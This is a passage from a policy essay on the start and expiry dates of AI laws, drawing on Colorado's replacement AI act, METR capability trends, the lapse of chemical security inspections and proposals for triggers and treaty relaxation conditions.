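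Legislators then replaced the law before it took effect. They introduced SB 26-189 on May 1 and passed it through both chambers by May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) lists the requirements the new law dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Businesses must still tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the system's part in it within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

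The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, 11 months after the original date and in the month Polis and Weiser requested in 2025. Colorado used that time to rewrite the law as well as prepare for it. The original text remained law through each postponement while its opponents negotiated a weaker version. Supporters of the original could fairly argue that they lost most of the law because of the delay, although Polis had wanted changes from the beginning and might have got them anyway.

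### Rules due on the day the duties begin

Colorado's 2024 law let the attorney general choose whether to write rules, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes, but the new law requires them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets a deadline of January 1, 2027 for rules on explanations, corrections and human review, the same day businesses must start providing all three. If the attorney general adopts the rules on that day, companies will have no time to read them before they must comply. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the first year's work, assuming the department would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

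According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the office filed draft rules on August 11, promised a revised draft by September 23 and set a hearing for October 26. The revised draft came out on October 6. At the hearing stage, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on the Chamber's behalf that such a statement does not bind the office later and does not define those terms. The Chamber speaks for businesses that would welcome almost any delay, but it is right that a promise of leniency is a poor substitute for a fixed start date. The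 Chamber's alternative, to start some duties before others, would harm the public less than a full year's wait.

The act takes effect on January 1, except for a few provisions, such as the power to write rules, that took effect when it passed. Davis Polk describes the January start as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules, but the act contains no such condition. If the rules were late, the act's wording would still require businesses to give people explanations and reviews.

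However, they might not face any penalty for failing to provide them, because of the xAI case. On April 27, the federal magistrate judge approved the agreed pause in enforcement and extended it to any replacement law passed in the same session (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*). xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the attorney general's office adopted final rules on January 1, xAI could file as late as January 29, and the order sets no deadline for the court's ruling. Later rules would lengthen the pause. The protection for those violations is permanent, so the state could not later penalise a company that ignored the law throughout January, unless the court changed the terms.

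The January date was still in place on November 20, when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reviewed the law in *A view from DC*. More than two and a half years after Colorado passed its first AI law, businesses have yet to carry out any of its main duties.

### Should the law wait for the regulator?

Frazier thinks sunrise clauses could prevent this kind of muddle. States have struggled to hire the people they need to enforce privacy laws, which he says leads to arbitrary enforcement. AI bills often create new agencies with even harder jobs. He and Dickinson give the example of an agency that receives a model card, a developer's document describing an AI system and how it performed in tests. If nobody at the agency can evaluate the card, they argue, requiring it produces "theater, not safety". A sunrise clause could keep a law from starting until staff, agreed measurements or independent testers are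 ready.

Frazier's main example is the California Privacy Protection Agency, which had to write rules under the California Privacy Rights Act. It missed its statutory deadlines, and a court postponed enforcement of the rules. He suggests that the duties should have waited until the agency had hired a set number of technical and operational staff. An appeal court overturned the postponement in February 2024, finding that the act did not require a year's gap between rules and enforcement. The reversal complicates his example but supports his case for writing such conditions into the law, since legislators can't count on judges to add them. The agency's rules on automated decisions took much longer. They start on January 1, 2027, about six years after voters approved the act, and until then that part of the act was, in Zweifel-Keegan's words, "essentially a placeholder".

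Frazier's other example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, is weaker. Medium-sized businesses spent about $3 million complying with it, a much larger share of their budgets than the $16 million Fortune 500 companies spent. Frazier would have delayed enforcement until the EU had a clearer process for smaller firms. But companies already had two years between the regulation's adoption and its start, and a fully staffed regulator would not by itself have made compliance cheap.

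The main danger of a sunrise clause is that a legislature can block a law by declining to fund the regulator. Opponents who lack the votes for repeal would only need to keep the agency's budget below the level the clause requires, which they could do quietly in a spending bill with hundreds of other items. After passing the law, supporters would still have to win a budget fight every year before it protected anyone. Colorado's appropriation for 0.4 of an employee would probably fail any serious test of capacity, so under Frazier's clause the Colorado law's duties might not start in 2027.

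Someone also has to decide whether the condition is met. That could be an attorney general who had publicly asked for a delay, as Weiser did in 2025, and companies could sue over the certification that the office was ready. A headcount is easier to verify than "capacity", but an agency could meet it by hiring 20 people who know nothing about AI.

A law that delays duties until the regulator is ready can limit the delay with a backstop date. The duties would then start when the regulator was ready or on a fixed date, whichever came first, as in the Commission's original proposal for the high-risk rules. If legislators underfunded the agency, the law would still take effect but would be badly enforced, which would give them some reason to fund it. Drafters could also let simple duties begin immediately. For example, a company can keep records of its automated decisions before the regulator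 has staff to read them, and the regulator could use those records later.

### How a delayed start uses up a temporary law

Dickinson and Frazier call sunrise and sunset clauses complements, because a law would start only when the government could enforce it and continue only if the results justified it. The two can conflict if the expiry date is counted from enactment, because a delayed start then shortens the time the law is in force. A law that starts 18 months after enactment and expires at 36 months is in force for only 18 months.

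The evidence would cover even less time. If legislators want a report six months before the expiry date and the reviewer needs three months to write it, data collection would have to stop in month 27, after nine months of operation. Those months would be unusual because companies would still be learning the rules and the regulator would probably be issuing more warnings than fines. The Great American AI Act has a milder version of this problem because its audits would begin about a year into a three-year term.

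Postponing a law's start date leaves even less time to evaluate it if the expiry date stays the same. A law due to be in force for 18 months would have only seven left after a delay of 11 months, like Colorado's, and two after a delay of 16 months, like the EU's. If its reviewer was due to stop collecting data nine months after the original start date, even the 11-month delay would mean that data collection ended two months before the duties began. Supporters would then have to win renewal with almost no results to point to, because of the delay rather than the law's design. Companies that disliked the law would have a strong reason to ask for more time to prepare, because each extra month would shorten its time in force.

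A freeze on state laws needs no such preparation and can begin at once. If a federal package combined an immediate freeze with safety duties that started after 18 months, and both expired three years after enactment, states would lose their power for three years in exchange for 18 months of federal protection.

One provision of Colorado's new law expires on January 1, 2030. Until then, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible and the violation was neither knowing nor repeated. Enforcement will become stricter after that, because companies will no longer be entitled to this time. The same subsection requires the attorney general to report each January, starting in 2028, on enforcement actions and on how many companies used their 60 days. This reporting requirement expires too, so legislators will get only two reports before the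 60-day rule ends. The first can cover only 2027, when the court order may have prevented enforcement for part of the year, so legislators may have just one full year of figures when they decide whether to keep the rule.

Drafters can avoid most of these problems by starting a law's term on the day its duties begin. A law with a three-year term would then operate for three years, however often its start date moved. Companies would not know the expiry date at enactment, but they would know it as soon as the start date was certain. If the start depended on a sunrise clause, the law would also need a backstop date, or it could remain in statute indefinitely, never taking effect or expiring.

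## Whether automatic expiry suits risks that may grow

A rule about AI can become outdated within a few years, which is the main reason to give it an expiry date. But AI systems may also become more dangerous in that time. If they do, the rule will expire when losing it would do the most harm.

Some AI rules become less necessary with time. A duty to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot might matter little once everybody assumes they are. The objection that risks may grow applies mainly to duties meant to prevent serious harm from the most capable systems, because those systems are changing fastest.

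### Ten doublings in three years

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a widely used measure of how quickly they are improving. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system is predicted to complete half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to how long the task takes a human.

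*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, the horizon would double ten times before a three-year law expired, growing about 1,000-fold. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and a thousand times that is more than 13 years of full-time work.

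This calculation measures task length, not risk. METR draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that a computer can check. Progress is slower on tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times what Google recorded in its own.

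The objection to expiry doesn't depend on the trend holding exactly. If the doubling time were twice as long, the horizon would still grow 32-fold in three years. METR's rate would multiply the horizon by about ten million over the seven years of the testing programme in S. 2938, but this figure should not be treated as a forecast.

More capable systems could also make people safer, for example by helping to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war (Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Radical Optionality*). The paper also cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and notes that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. Legislators who set an expiry date today are guessing how these benefits and risks will balance out years from now.

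### Weighing a lapse against an outdated rule

An expiry date can end a rule that people still need, while a permanent law can preserve one that they don't. The following model is an original illustration of that choice, with assumed numbers. It uses five quantities:

- r is the chance that the rule is still needed on the expiry date.
- p is the chance that the legislature renews a needed rule.
- q is the chance that the legislature repeals an unneeded permanent rule.
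- B is the loss from lacking a needed rule.
- C is the loss from keeping an unneeded one.

The expected loss from wrongly losing the rule under an expiry date is r(1 − p)B, and the expected loss from wrongly keeping it under a permanent law is (1 − r)(1 − q)C. If we ignore other errors, expiry does better when the second loss is larger than the first.

Suppose legislators renew 80 percent of needed rules and repeal only 10 percent of unneeded ones, so p is 0.8 and q is 0.1. If the rule has a 50 percent chance of still being needed, expiry does better as long as B is less than 4.5 times C. If the chance is 80 percent, the limit falls to 1.125 times C. The table gives the limit for other renewal rates, with q kept at 0.1.

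| Chance the rule is still needed | Needed rules renewed 50% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8C | 4.5C | 18C |
| 80% | 0.45C | 1.125C | 4.5C |

If B equalled C at enactment and grew by half each year, it would be about 3.4C after three years. At an 80 percent renewal rate, expiry would still be better for a rule with a 50 percent chance of being needed, but clearly worse for one with an 80 percent chance. A growing hazard can raise both B and r, the chance that the rule is needed, and both changes weaken the case for expiry.

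The model so far favours expiry too much because it leaves out the chance that legislators renew an unneeded rule. The American states kept about four-fifths of the boards and laws in the sunset reviews that Baugus and Bose collected, and nobody knows how many deserved it. If s is the chance that legislators renew an unneeded rule, the left side of the inequality becomes (1 − r)(1 − q − s)C. With s at 0.8 and an even chance that the rule is needed, the limit drops from 4.5C to 0.5C, because legislators would renew most unneeded rules along with the needed ones.

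For a freeze on state AI laws, growing risk instead strengthens the case for expiry. When a freeze lapses, states regain the power to regulate, so B is the cost of conflicting state rules and C is the cost of keeping states from responding to a danger. C grows as the danger grows. Early repeal is also unlikely. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became federal law in 2023 and conclude that Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad freeze.

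### The end of chemical security inspections

The renewal rate matters a great deal in this model, and the history of American security laws suggests how renewal can fail. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required plants that held dangerous chemicals to report them to the federal government, and required high-risk plants to follow a security plan approved by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Congress had extended the programme four times with bipartisan support, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

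In 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend the CFATS chemical security programme for two more years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that on July 26 Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, argued that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated the work of other agencies. The Senate went into recess without taking up the House bill, and the programme lapsed on July 28.

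Paul's complaint had some basis. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared CFATS with eight other chemical security programmes and found some duplicate requirements in six of them. It also found possible gaps, because the statute exempted certain plants. Congress could have used those findings to cut the overlap and close the gaps. Instead, the lapse ended every CFATS requirement at once, including those that no other programme duplicated.

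Plants no longer had to maintain their security plans or report their chemicals, and the agency could offer only voluntary help. In *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, Murray (2023) estimated the effects after four months. Before the lapse, the agency inspected 160 sites a month and found security gaps at more than a third of them. It also checked about 9,000 names a month against a terrorist watchlist, so plants had probably decided whether to give some 36,000 people access to dangerous chemicals without that check. At least 200 more plants had probably acquired chemicals that the programme would have covered.

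Kelly Murray, who led the agency's chemical security work, was urging Congress to restore the programme. The figures are for missed checks rather than attacks, and the watchlist checks had identified only just over ten people with possible terrorist ties since they began. But the agency had also lost its up-to-date record of where the dangerous chemicals were, which made the harm from the lapse harder to measure. If a duty to report AI incidents lapsed, Congress would likewise lose much of the evidence it needed to decide whether to restore it.

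A month after the lapse, the agency's director, Jen Easterly, warned in Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) that the risk was growing every day. The programme still appears to be lapsed more than three years later. In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* urged the government to offer plants voluntary vetting options, which would make little sense if compulsory vetting had returned. GAO counted 89 million people living or working near a plant with high-risk chemicals in 2025.

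The programme's four extensions and one failure happen to match the model's 80 percent renewal rate, but one programme is too little evidence to establish a rate. Its record does show how the risk of a lapse grows with each renewal needed. A three-year safety duty would need four renewals to last 15 years. If each had an independent 80 percent chance, the duty would have about a 41 percent chance of lasting that long.

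### Does a deadline make Congress act?

Supporters of sunset clauses can reply that without an expiry date, Congress might never revisit a law. An approaching expiry gives committees a reason to hold hearings and companies a reason to say what they want changed. If AI had become visibly more dangerous by then, legislators might also be more willing to renew a safety duty or strengthen it. In the model, if the renewal rate rises from 80 to 95 percent, expiry can be justified even when the loss from a lapse is up to four times as large.

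The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supports part of this reply. The act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with one another and with the government. It had a ten-year term and lapsed at the end of September 2025. Companies could still share information, but without the act's protection. Congress restored the act that November and has since passed short extensions, the latest of which runs to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

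The date did make Congress act, but mostly to extend the deadline briefly. Stopgap funding acts extend many expiring provisions at once. The one that President Trump signed on September 2, 2026 also extended the Environmental Protection Agency's power to collect fees under a chemicals law, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). Legislators who vote for such an act to keep the government open may not have considered whether each provision works.

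Opponents can also use a deadline to demand something in return for renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul, who now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will not accept a long-term renewal without a provision on speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035. The act has gone more than a year without a long-term renewal even with this support, and an AI safety duty that large developers disliked would have fewer allies.

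CFATS and the 2015 act show that a law can lapse without a majority ever deciding that it is unnecessary. The Senate usually needs every member's consent to pass a bill quickly, so one senator can delay renewal until the law expires. Both cases were chosen because they lapsed, so they cannot show how often renewal fails.

### Letting the details expire

A legislature can put an expiry date on the details of a law and leave its main duties permanent. For example, it could permanently require developers of the most capable AI models to publish a safety plan, but let the compute threshold that defines those models expire after two years. In the model's terms, the threshold has a low chance of still being needed in its present form, while the duty has a high one.

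Drafters must still say what happens if nobody replaces the threshold in time. If the definition disappeared, the permanent duty might apply to no one. The law could keep the old threshold until a new one takes effect, but then missing the deadline would have no consequence. It could instead fall back on a general standard, such as covering any model at least as capable as those already covered. Companies would dislike the uncertainty of that standard, which would give them a reason to help the legislature agree on a new number.

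California's SB 53 uses yearly reviews of its definitions instead of automatic expiry. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine whom the law covers, including that of a frontier model. If legislators ignore the recommendations, the old definitions remain, but the safety duties continue.

Winter and Bullock would go further and let an agency write the definition and update it. Their example is California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the bill passed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. This comparison overstates the gap, because the final run is only part of what a model costs to develop, but it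 still shows how quickly a spending threshold can miss an important model.

Giving an agency this power has two drawbacks. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups that the bill would never reach them, and an agency could later take that reassurance away. Agencies are also less accountable to voters than legislators are. A statute could limit both problems by letting the agency change the definition only within stated bounds.

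### Triggers in place of dates

A trigger ties a change in the law to an event or measurement. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, developers might have to pay for independent security tests once any model can break into a well-defended computer network without help. A trigger can also end a rule, or reopen it by requiring a legislative vote within 90 days of a serious incident.

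The condition has to remain measurable, which is difficult when AI is improving quickly. A law could use METR's time horizon, but in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. By November it was using longer tasks. A statute that named the earlier test would have relied on a measurement that no longer worked for the best models. METR also says it lacks the capacity to test all of the most capable models, so its results are an incomplete record of them. The law would have to fund someone to run the tests and keep replacing them.

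In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) describes aviation regulators' rules for software tools used to certify aircraft. If a tool's operating environment changes, its approval no longer holds unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. Zietsman proposes similar event triggers for the documents that organisations use to govern AI systems, with a maximum interval between reviews as a backstop.

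The aviation rule ends a permission, so if nobody does the work on time, the tool's users must stop relying on its old approval. A sunset clause on an AI safety duty ends a restriction, so the same delay frees the developer from the duty. Legislators worried about growing risk could follow the aviation approach by making exemptions, licences and protections from lawsuits expire while the duties stay in force. Companies would then have to seek renewal, and they generally have the money and motivation to do so.

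### When to relax a limit on AI

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke examines a similar choice for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. The treaty's "relaxation condition" would determine when the cap rises. Finke judges each possible condition by whether it reflects the true level of risk, whether countries can verify it, how much freedom it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

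A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, because the passage of time does not show whether AI has become safer to develop. Finke adds that developers who expected the limit to end could spend its final years preparing to expand rapidly, and that lobbyists would all have the same date to focus on. A three-year domestic law could have the same effect if companies held back their riskiest projects until it expired.

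Progress in preparedness, such as better safety research or stronger defences against cyberattacks, is an accurate criterion but harder to verify. Experts could disagree about whether a safety method worked, and companies would have a financial interest in the answer. A period without serious incidents is easier to confirm, but it may only show that the cap was working. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose.

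Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing it. If countries could not agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. This gives them time to learn what to measure, but a country that wanted the cap gone could refuse to agree. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of countries approve the conditions if unanimity seems too unlikely.

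Countries have to consent to a treaty, and many will do so only if they can see a way out. A legislature can regulate AI companies without their consent, so it has less reason to accept a fixed end date. It could use Finke's idea more safely by keeping a duty in force until an independent body found that stated conditions had been met and the legislature voted to relax the duty. The cap in Finke's treaty would also rise in steps, so governments could stop raising it if the first step went badly.

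### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock share some of the sunset advocates' concerns. They think governments are bad at predicting technology and that regulations are hard to undo, so they want to avoid heavy regulation for now. But they would spend a lot on the ability to regulate later, by hiring experts, collecting information from developers, testing models and protecting whistleblowers. They call this strategy "radical optionality" because it is meant to keep as many options open as possible.

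An expiry date on that capacity would work against the strategy, because an office that closed in year three could not reopen quickly in year four. The Congressional Research Service reported that after CFATS lapsed, some observers feared that both the agency and the plants would lose their chemical security expertise. Such a loss would continue for some time after Congress restored the law.

The measures they recommend would also place little burden on companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. C is small when an unneeded rule imposes so little burden. If B were ten times C, with the renewal and repeal rates used earlier, a permanent rule would do better whenever the chance of needing it was above about 31 percent.

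Winter and Bullock's argument depends on a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years. Someone who doubts this could reasonably see an expiry date as protection against an office that keeps looking for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that danger and rely on elected officials to control the agencies. They also accept that most of their proposals would become redundant if AI progress levelled off. If a slowdown lasted, Congress could be required to vote on whether to shrink the office, which would stay in place if the vote never happened.
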